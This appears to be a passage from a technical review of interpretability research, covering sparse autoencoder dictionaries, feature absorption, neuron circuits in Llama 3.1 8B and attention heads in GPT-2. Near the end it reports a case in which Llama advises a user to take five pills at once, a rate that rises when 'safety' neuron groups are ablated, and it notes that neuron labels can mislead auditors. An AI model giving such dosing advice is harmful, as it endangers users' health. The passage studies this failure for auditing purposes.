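Here $x$ is the vector of neuron activations, $f$ holds the activations of the dictionary entries, and $\lVert f \rVert_1$ is their sum. This L1 penalty replaces L0, which has no useful gradient. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the directions of the entries, and the researchers fixed each column's length at 1. Otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking $f$ and lengthening the columns. When an entry stopped activating during training, the researchers gave it new weights, chosen to fit inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing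 badly.

The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 entries. Most of the analysis used one with 4,096 entries, eight times the number of neurons. Of these entries, 168 were never active on a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 were almost never active. The researchers set both groups aside.

### A mixed neuron and a feature that no neuron reveals

One of the 512 neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Calling it a "Korean neuron" after an ablation test on Korean text would repeat the mistake in the example of the invented surname head.

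Arabic script is the opposite case. It makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, and when Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 examples that most strongly activate each neuron, they found only one in Arabic, for a neuron that mostly responds to English. Someone who looked only at neurons would conclude that the model doesn't represent Arabic script.

The dictionary has an entry for Arabic script, which accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active and 98% of those where its activation is high. When the entry is barely active, the share falls to 25%. Subtracting the entry's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, and forcing the entry to its maximum value made the model produce Arabic script. The autoencoder's training did not use the model's output weights, so these effects are good evidence that the model uses the entry's direction.

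The feature's direction is spread across many neurons, each of which also contributes to other features. At least 27 neurons have coefficients with an absolute value of 0.1 or more, and the three largest by that measure are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

Most of the dictionary appears to be similarly spread across many neurons. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose comments appear with the paper, replicated the experiment on another one-layer model. About 4% of the dictionary directions were each well explained by a single neuron, another 4% by two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92% were spread widely. The kurtosis of the directions still indicated that the neuron basis was privileged.

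### How much clearer the features were

Adam Jermyn, one of the researchers, scored 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. He gave each a score of up to 14, based on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the effect on the logits. He scored examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest.

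The team also had Claude write an explanation of each neuron and feature. In one test, Claude used the explanations to predict activations on new text, and its predictions were more accurate for features than for neurons. In another, it judged which tokens each neuron or feature would make more likely. Separately, the team searched a second transformer, trained from a different random seed, for the closest match to each neuron or feature.

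| Measure | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Median human score, out of 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Average accuracy at judging likely next tokens (chance is 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the closest match in the second transformer | 0.46 | 0.72 |

The human scores come from one team member rating a small sample, but the gap is very large. A score of 0 means he could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

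The activation-prediction test is weaker evidence. Bricken and colleagues also ran it on a control model, made by shuffling the trained model's weights, and the control's features had a higher median score than the trained model's. Many of the control's features respond to one particular token wherever it occurs, which makes them easy to explain and predict. The trained model's features did better on the human scores and the next-token test, since the shuffled model's features affect the logits in ways that make no sense.

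The experiment established that directions other than neurons can be much easier to describe and that the model uses at least some of them, but not that the dictionary lists the model's own units. A dictionary with eight times as many entries as neurons can give each entry a narrower role, which makes it easier to describe whether or not the network divides its computation that way. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier work in which a cluster of dictionary entries in GPT-2 reconstructed the weekday names as points on a circle. Each entry may be clear by itself, while the network represents the whole circle. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether models are composed of features or features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

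### Entries that split and combine

The experimenter chooses the number of entries, and this choice changes what the entries are. With 512 entries, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. With 4,096 they found three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred entries for the word "the" in different contexts.

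Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would yield an ideal set of features, which smaller dictionaries summarize. Leask and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, adding entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. Some entries improved the reconstruction, which meant they carried information the smaller dictionary lacked. Others made it worse because they duplicated something already there. The dictionary with 1,536 entries had 657 with no close counterpart in the 768-entry dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure".

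That shows small dictionaries are incomplete. Larger ones don't fully solve this, because many of their entries are combinations rather than finer pieces. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary with one entry for each colour and each shape needs six entries, and two must be active to describe a coloured shape. A dictionary with one entry for each combination, such as "blue square", needs nine entries but only one active at a time. It is therefore sparser, even though it doesn't show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

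To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a 49,152-entry dictionary. The second autoencoder split an entry for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right entry from five options 73% of the time. The second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts left out much of what distinguishes an entry.

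A combined dictionary entry may sometimes match a feature the model actually has. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that a model with separate features for "the" and for physics can only add their effects on the next token, while a single feature for "the" in physics text allows a sharper prediction. We can't tell from dictionary size alone whether the model has the separate features or the combined one.

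### Absorption, and a comparison with supervised probes

Entries produced by splitting still do what their labels suggest. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports a less visible problem. In a dictionary for the model Gemma 2 2B, one entry is active on tokens that start with S, but not on the token "short". A separate entry for "short" carries the first-letter information instead. When the researchers removed the starts-with-S direction from the "short" entry, that entry no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

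The sparsity penalty causes this. Let $p$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "short" is $p + s$. A dictionary with entries $p$ and $s$ reconstructs it with both entries active at strength 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. A dictionary with entries $p$ and $(p+s)/\sqrt2$ reconstructs it equally well with only the second entry active, at strength $\sqrt2$, for a penalty of about 1.41. The combined entry has no disadvantage elsewhere, because "short" always starts with S. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the entry for "starts with S" is inactive on "short".

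Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones.

The same study compared dictionary entries with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled activations. No dictionary's first-letter entries matched the probe. The probe had the advantage of labels, which the autoencoder did not use. But someone who already knows which concept to monitor can usually collect labels, so the probe is the sensible comparison for that purpose. An entry that seems to track deception but misses some cases without any sign of it would be unreliable for monitoring.

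### Different runs, different dictionaries

Training twice with different random seeds also gives different dictionary entries. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries for an MLP in Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the entries recurred between runs. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than the newer TopK kind, which drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

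How much this matters depends on which entries fail to recur. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each entry reappeared. Many appeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. Removing unstable entries had little effect on the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable entries also occupied similar subspaces from run to run. Different seeds seem to produce different axes within the same region, much as one can rotate the residual stream without changing the function.

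In many models, however, the most important entries are not stable. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ranked entries by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random. Over the whole dictionary, more important entries were slightly more reproducible, as Gerasimov and colleagues would predict, but this pattern failed at the top of the ranking, where researchers usually look.

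Delisle and Tan traced it to the outlier coordinates of the residual stream, whose huge values put most of the variance along a single direction. Suppose the activation to rebuild is $(10, 0)$. One entry along $(1, 0)$ with activation 10 can rebuild it. Two entries along $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$, each with activation 8.33, can too, because their second coordinates cancel. TopK doesn't favor either solution, so training with different seeds produces different sets of entries. Ablating one of the pair leaves $(5, -6.67)$, which has a large second coordinate that the original lacked. The model's loss rises, which makes the entry look important. In four models, removing only the part of each entry that lies outside the dominant direction reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage.

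An L1 penalty does distinguish the two solutions, since the activations sum to 10 in one and 16.67 in the other. Adding such a penalty to TopK training in GPT-2 raised agreement among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%. Delisle and Tan also tried plain ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty, the type Bricken and colleagues used, on eight models, and agreement was 95% or more in all of them. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards also worked.

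Absorption lowers the training loss for every seed, so independent runs can learn the same misleading entry. Agreement between runs therefore does not prove that the entries are units the network itself uses.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

Every dictionary also leaves an error, $x - \hat{x}$, that no entry describes. In the one-layer model, replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as removing the MLP would. Researchers therefore say that the dictionary recovers 79% of the MLP's contribution. The largest dictionary, with 131,072 entries, recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned that such percentages make the method look better than it is, because a model with its MLP removed is a very weak baseline. A transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP could score similarly.

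Variance explained can flatter it far more. If a share $w_1$ of the variance lies along one dominant direction and the dictionary reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, then

$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share of the total}}{1 - w_1}$$

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the factor is about 890. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. A circuit made of dictionary entries must either include the error as one large unexplained unit or describe a slightly different model. Chanin and colleagues included the error, adding it back in their experiments so that the model's output stayed the same.

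### Scaling up, and repairs to the method

Defenders first addressed the doubt that the method would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million entries. They worked on the residual stream at the middle layer, partly because a single MLP may hold only a piece of a feature that spans layers. One entry is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Many entries respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. Changing these entries' activations changed the model's behaviour in ways that fitted their labels.

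This settled the engineering question, but it is weaker evidence about what the units are. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves nearly 12 million in use. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so up to 35% could be missing. Templeton and colleagues described their set of features as incomplete and said they had no rigorous way to check whether it captures the model's computations.

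Other defenders have changed the training. *C2R* (2026) adds a term that encourages consistency across samples, and reports less absorption and less overlap between entries in Gemma 2 2B and in an 8-billion-parameter model, with reconstruction about as good as before. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many runs and built a new dictionary from those that recurred most often. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one. These results suggest that some of the faults come from particular training objectives and not from dictionaries in general, though researchers still have to choose a dictionary size.

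Several of the critics still think the method is worth keeping. Paulo and Belrose call a dictionary a "pragmatically useful decomposition", and Leask and colleagues advise choosing its size to suit the task. Dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to label. For example, few people would have trained a probe for base64 strings that encode ordinary text. For a concept known in advance, a probe may well be better. The ratings in the one-layer model could not show whether learned features also work better than neurons as the parts of a circuit, a question Arora and colleagues later studied in Llama 3.1 8B.

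## Neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B

Early comparisons of circuits also favoured learned features over neurons. In *RelP* (2025), Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues traced circuits for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. About 100 sparse autoencoder features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The study used a benchmark from Samuel Marks and others, who had already reported the same pattern.

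Arora and colleagues argued that such comparisons had used the wrong neurons. They measured the MLP activations before the down-projection, whereas earlier researchers had counted the coordinates of the MLP output, after the down-projection, as neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues found neuron circuits about as small as circuits made of SAE features.

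### Why the down-projection matters

The MLP output is part of the residual stream, where we have no particular reason to expect features to line up with coordinates. Suppose a single neuron carries all the information about whether a subject is plural. Its activation is 2 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, and it writes to a four-coordinate stream along the direction $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. A later layer reads along the same direction, so the neuron adds 2 to the score for "are" when the subject is plural.

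A researcher who measures before the down-projection can account for this effect with one unit. After the down-projection, the same signal is $(1, -1, 1, 1)$ and each coordinate contributes 0.5 to the score, so the researcher needs all four. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 coordinates, so recovering half of a signal spread evenly over them would take 2,048 units.

Each layer has 14,336 neurons, more than three times the number of output coordinates, so the neurons' advantage doesn't come from having fewer of them to search.

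### The agreement test

Arora and colleagues used four tasks from the Marks benchmark. Each example pairs a sentence with a nearly identical one that needs the other form of the verb.

| Task | Sentence and verb | Partner and verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents … are | The parent … is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers … like | The athlete that the manager … likes |
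| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like … does | The athletes that the managers like … do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars … have | The secretary near the cars … has |

For each task, they used 300 pairs to score every unit and took the $k$ highest-scoring units as the circuit. They then tested the circuit on 40 other pairs, replacing the activation of each unit outside it with that unit's average. They measured behaviour by the logit difference between the two verbs. They repeated this for many values of $k$ and several kinds of unit, including neurons, MLP output coordinates and SAE features.

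The SAEs came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and had eight times as many entries as the stream has coordinates. Arora and colleagues let a circuit include an SAE's reconstruction error as a single unit, which helps the SAEs in the comparison.

Each circuit contains only one kind of unit, so the attention heads keep working when the researchers ablate neurons. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the circuit recovers what the MLPs contribute to agreement, though its neurons may still need the rest of the model to produce agreement.

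### How to score a neuron

Testing neurons one at a time would take hundreds of thousands of runs for each sentence, so researchers estimate their effects from gradients. The gradient $\partial m/\partial v$ is the rate at which the logit difference $m$ changes as a unit's activation $v$ changes. Let $x$ be the original sentence, $x'$ its partner, and $\Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$. Multiplying the gradient by $\Delta v$ roughly estimates how much the logit difference would change if the unit had its activation from the partner sentence.

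The estimate is poor when the effect levels off. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 for the original sentence and 0 for its partner. Suppose also that the logit difference rises one for one with the activation up to 1.5 and then stays flat. The gradient at 2 is zero, so the neuron gets a score of zero, although changing its activation to 0 would lower the logit difference by 1.5.

*Integrated gradients* reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the two activations:

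$$\mathrm{IG}(v) \approx \Delta v \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{\,v(x') + \frac{i}{n}\Delta v}$$

Arora and colleagues used $n = 10$ steps, which puts the points in the example at 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. The gradient is 1 at seven of them and 0 at the other three, so the score is $2 \times 0.7 = 1.4$. This is close to the true 1.5, but computing it takes ten backward passes through the model.

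*RelP*, short for relevance patching, needs only one. The researcher runs the model normally on the original sentence and records the values inside its nonlinear operations. During the backward pass, those values count as constants:

| Operation | What the model computes | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x_i \big/ \sqrt{\epsilon + \overline{x^2}}$ | The denominator is a constant |
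| SiLU | $z\,\sigma(z)$ | $\sigma(z)$ is a constant |
| Attention | $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ | The weights $A_{ij}$ are constants |
| Multiplication in a gated MLP | $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ | Half the usual gradient |

The neuron's score is $\Delta v$ times the gradient in this simplified model. Only the scoring uses the simplification, and the tests of faithfulness and completeness run on the original model.

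The last row of the table corrects for double counting. When $\sigma(z)$ is treated as a constant, a gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both grow in proportion to the input. Suppose they are $3x$ and $2x$, so the activation is $6x^2$. At $x = 1$ the activation is 6 and the gradient is 12, so multiplying the input by the gradient assigns 12 units of credit to an activation of 6. Halving the gradient makes the credit equal the activation. Without this correction, credit would double again at every MLP along a path. Arora and colleagues proved that the corrected scores add up to the quantity they are meant to explain.

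Because the method treats the attention weights as constants, it assigns no importance to a neuron that matters only by changing where a later head attends.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues checked RelP against the real effect of swapping in activations from another prompt, using a task in which the model must work out which of two named people receives an object. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's scores correlated at 0.956 with the real effects, compared with 0.006 for the plain gradient estimate. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. When Arora and colleagues tried RelP on circuits made of whole heads and MLPs in Llama 3.1, its average score only matched the best older method's.

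### How many neurons the circuits needed

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates that did equally well, but still somewhat larger than SAE circuits. RelP closed the remaining gap, and about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

Most of the improvement came from the choice of unit. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP in Pythia-70M, and their neuron circuits were still much larger than their feature circuits. But Llama is a very different model, and its gated MLPs may also have helped. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating lets a model store more features while keeping its activations sparse.

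They repeated the comparison on the 2 and 9 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. Neuron circuits were again far smaller than circuits of output coordinates, and were close in size to SAE circuits. For the smaller model they tried SAEs of two widths, and the wider ones did not yield noticeably smaller circuits.

In another check, they scored the units without the partner sentences, using zero in place of $v(x')$. This matters because researchers often can't construct a matching partner for the behaviour they want to study. Circuits still needed far fewer neurons than output coordinates, whether the researchers replaced the ablated activations with averages or zeros.

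The number of neurons understates how complicated a circuit is, because a reader also has to follow the connections. When Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest connections between them, they needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

A small circuit is more useful if its neurons correspond to steps a person can follow. Jack Lindsey and others at Anthropic had studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They used cross-layer transcoders, which are trained to stand in for the MLPs and have features that can write to several layers. They found features for the intermediate step, Texas, as well as for the answer, Austin.

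Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions. They wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and scored neurons by their contribution to the sum of the five highest logits. They included a neuron in the circuit if it contributed at least 0.5% of that sum.

For the Dallas question, this gave 257 neurons. The researchers read descriptions of these neurons that a language model had written for an earlier project, and picked 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three). The groups match those Lindsey and others found in a different model with a different method.

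The researchers chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions, so the neat groups are weak evidence by themselves. Some neurons also fit their group only loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un".

Steering provides better evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4 and recorded the model's most likely answer. Steering five of the groups changed that answer as their names suggest. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model answered with the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the most likely answer. Multipliers as large as 4 or −4 can push neurons well outside their normal range, so a changed answer is better evidence that a group can control a step than of how much the model normally relies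 on that group.

One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect alone. It is neuron 8079 in layer 23, written L23/N8079- because its activation is negative on these questions. A gated neuron's activation can have either sign, and each sign has a separate description. The one for L23/N8079- is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". The researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. On most of them, this switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

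This neuron comes close to a one-to-one match with a feature, unlike the hypothetical agreement head. Its role is consistent across many questions and matches a description written without reference to this task. But the questions are all about state capitals, so the test doesn't show what the neuron does in other text.

### Small circuits do not require neurons with one meaning

A small circuit can still consist of polysemantic neurons, and some neurons in the agreement circuits are hard to label. L30/N11158 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. L30/N13476 is positive at the end of English phrases such as "Chen and Sandino" and negative on plural verbs and nouns in other languages. Both are related to grammatical number, which may be why they appear in the circuit, but neither has a short, accurate label. Others are easier to label, such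 as L17/N4140, which is positive on plural nouns in several languages.

A neuron's description can be very different from its role in a task, as addition shows. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose contribution depends on the last digit of the answer. They found at least one good detector for each digit. L21/N10677- separates sums ending in 1 from all others almost perfectly, but its description mentions the word "and" before lists. L24/N8034+ contributes when the sum is in the sixties, but its description refers to the history around Lyndon B. Johnson, US president from 1963 to 1969. That neuron may represent a single concept, a six in the tens place, which its description omits. Someone searching the descriptions for arithmetic would not find these neurons.

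Learned features still score higher than neurons on direct ratings of interpretability. *DUNE* (2026) compares the two in one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a very small model. Neurons had an automated interpretability score of 63.4, and the features of a small SAE scored 80.2. Using the SAE's clearer units means giving up an exact account of the model, because its reconstruction explained only about 81% of the variance in the activations, whereas the neurons account for all of it.

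The benchmark is also narrow. Its sentences follow templates that put words with the same role in the same position, and the test without partner sentences used the same templates. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the same neurons would appear in circuits for more varied text. It traces a separate circuit for each input and measures the share of neurons that recur in at least half of the circuits. The median share was 4.5% with RelP and 3.9% with a method based on integrated gradients. Circuits of whole heads and MLPs, by contrast, reused the same parts across inputs. The few neurons that did recur had a strong causal effect, so L23/N8079 may be of a real but uncommon type.

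The two scoring methods also selected different neurons. On average, only 16% of the neurons in either method's circuit for a task were in both circuits. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the existence of two faithful circuits with little overlap. The near-perfect completeness scores in Llama make two circuits with no overlap unlikely. If removing 200 neurons removes nearly all of the behaviour, the remaining neurons probably don't contain a second full circuit. But another circuit could share some of the 200 and perform just as well, so the listed neurons are not necessarily the only mechanism for agreement.

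In the case studies, Arora and colleagues also excluded by hand 12 neurons that are always active and that appeared in the circuits for every dataset, at many token positions. Leaving them out makes a diagram easier to read, and they probably have little to do with capitals in particular. But the model may still need them to answer the question, in which case the diagram omits part of the computation. They also fit poorly with the idea that each neuron has its own describable job.

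### Anthropic's neuron baseline

Anthropic's researchers had tried neurons and preferred transcoders. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) compared cross-layer transcoders, ordinary transcoders for each layer, and neurons, setting neuron activations below a chosen threshold to zero. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the neurons on all the paper's metrics for how interpretable the units are and how accurately they reproduce the model.

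Arora and colleagues objected that this comparison changed more than the units. A test of what transcoders add would keep the gradient-based tracing method and replace only the transcoder features with neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had instead selected neurons by how active they were, which can differ greatly from how much they affect the output. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 0.5 and adds 4 to a logit per unit of activation, while another has an activation of 3 and adds 0.1 per unit. The first contributes 2 to the logit and the second 0.3, but an activation threshold of 1 keeps only the second. In Llama, a rule that removes every activation below a positive threshold would also discard L23/N8079 on the capitals questions, where its activation is negative.

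Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons become easier to interpret at higher activations, so for their comparison of circuit diagrams they set the threshold roughly where neurons were as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries. They were asking whether interpretable units could stand in for the MLPs on all kinds of text, whereas Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons control one behaviour. A small set of neurons can control one behaviour even if neurons fail that broader test. Ameisen and colleagues also wrote that tracing circuits with MLP neurons can "still produce useful insights".

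A later study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, narrowed the disagreement. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) searched 13 public transcoders for features that closely match a single neuron in both what they read and what they write, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for each. These "neuron features" made up a substantial share of the active features in late layers.

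The evidence that the remaining features were parts of the model was weaker. They varied more between training runs, stayed closer to their random starting values, and did not match the MLP's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how its output responds to small changes in its input. This supports using neurons as units in late layers, where a transcoder may partly be relearning them. It doesn't show that neurons are good units in early and middle layers, where fewer features matched a neuron. An unstable feature could still be a convenient way to describe several neurons acting together.

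### Grouping neurons automatically

Arora and colleagues acknowledged that a reasonably comprehensive circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), groups the neurons, using an automatic procedure in place of the hand-picking in the Texas study.

The procedure describes each neuron in the circuit by how much each prompt token contributed to its activation and how much the neuron raised or lowered each candidate for the next token. It groups neurons that are similar on both lists of values, using the harmonic mean of the two similarities. Two neurons with similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 get a combined score of 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions therefore end up in different groups.

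Researchers usually describe a neuron from the text around the tokens where it is most active. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers, so this method works poorly in later layers.

A language model then writes a description of each group, and a second model scores the description by using it to predict the values in the lists. On eight groups from the original Texas study, an expert's descriptions of what the neurons respond to scored 0.78 on average and the language model's 0.77. For descriptions of the neurons' effect on the output, the expert scored 0.65 and the language model 0.81. The language model had an advantage because the researchers used the same scoring method to choose the best of its 20 attempts.

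On the capitals questions, the procedure sorted the neurons into 64 groups. For the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing the group labelled "capital city first token" made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Zeroing the "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Most other groups had little effect when zeroed alone. These results are stronger evidence for the intermediate steps than the original steering experiment, because nobody chose the neurons by hand and the intervention was less extreme.

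A simpler grouping method may be enough. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model descriptions of individual units and asked it to group the units. On a similar capitals task, the model produced a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts.

Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to a failure of Llama's safety training. In the prompt, a hurried user has five pills left over and can't remember which to take next, and the model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. Without intervention, the model gave harmful advice in 28% of responses. Setting a group of 13 neurons labelled "pills safety redirect" to zero raised this rate to 88%, and the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%. Doubling a group of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" raised the rate of harmful advice to 90%.

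The labels were less reliable for other groups. Setting the group labelled "unsafe pill advice framing" to zero doubled the rate of harmful advice to 56%. Removing another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", eliminated harmful advice. An auditor who relied on the labels to make the model safer would have removed the first group and kept the second.

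## Single attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The work on neuron circuits in Llama left the attention heads intact, although all information that moves between tokens goes through them. Models have far fewer heads than neurons. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often use, has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Researchers could therefore hope to examine each head and name it for what it does, and the first results were encouraging.

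### Heads that seemed to have one job

The best-known example is the *induction head*, which Elhage and colleagues found in small models without MLPs. In "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head raises the probability of "sat", because "sat" followed "cat" the first time. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "sat" also records that "cat" came before it. At the second "cat", the induction head's QK circuit finds that position, and its OV circuit copies "sat".

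In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested for induction heads by giving models a repeated sequence of random tokens, so that phrases memorized in training could not help. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the current token's last appearance, and raises the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than one layer, such heads formed early in training, just as the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text. Removing the heads from small attention-only models greatly reduced this ability.

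Some heads that pass the test do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one induction head attends from a German sentence to the matching places in its English and French versions. Another works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. Olsson and colleagues suggested that these heads apply the induction rule to features more abstract than exact tokens.

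Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, explained a whole behaviour of GPT-2 small in terms of its attention heads. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and it assigns the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences. To find the heads responsible, they used a technique they called path patching. They replaced a head's output with its output on a version of the sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach the logits directly but not through other heads.

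Replacing heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer, then head, both counted from zero) lowered the preference for "Mary" the most. These heads attend strongly to "Mary", and their OV circuits copy names. When Wang and colleagues passed a name through one of these OV circuits and on to the logits, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They therefore named them *name movers*.

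Working backwards in the same way, they found four heads that turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and others that detect the repeated name. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. With all other heads ablated, it kept 87% of the model's average logit difference between the two names.

The same circuit gave early signs that a head's name might not describe everything it does. When the researchers removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Two heads in the circuit were induction heads, but later heads used their output as a pointer to the first "John", not as a copy of the next token.

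Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what this pointer contained. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it mostly records whether the repeated name came before or after "and". When they gave the model's induction layers the activations from sentences with different names at different positions, keeping only the order relative to "and", 93% of the logit difference remained. When they instead changed only "and" to "alongside", 43% remained.

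Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, lowered the probability of the right name. Wang and colleagues speculated that these "negative" heads help the model avoid overconfidence. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studied head 10.7 on text from the whole training distribution and found that its main role is to make a token less likely when earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. This accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect. "Mary" is such a token, so the head lowers the probability of the right answer on the name task, although its general effect is to keep the model from copying too readily.

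### A survey of every head in GPT-2 small

Kissane and colleagues also looked for the roles of all 144 heads. For each layer, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of its twelve heads, placed end to end before the output matrix. Each dictionary direction $d_i$ then has twelve pieces, one for each head. The relative length of piece $k$ estimates how much of feature $i$ head $k$ writes:

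$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

For each head, Robert Krzyzanowski took the ten features with the highest share and examined the text that activated them. For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the other 130 heads, about 90%, probably perform at least two tasks each.

The 90% figure is an estimate based on reading features. The researchers confirmed one case, head 10.2, by a method that does not use the autoencoder. This head helps copy the "8" in text such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and it helps predict the string of letters and digits at the end of web addresses. Removing it raised the loss on both tasks more than removing any other head in layer 10. Ten features are a small sample, so some of the 14 apparently monosemantic heads may have other jobs too.

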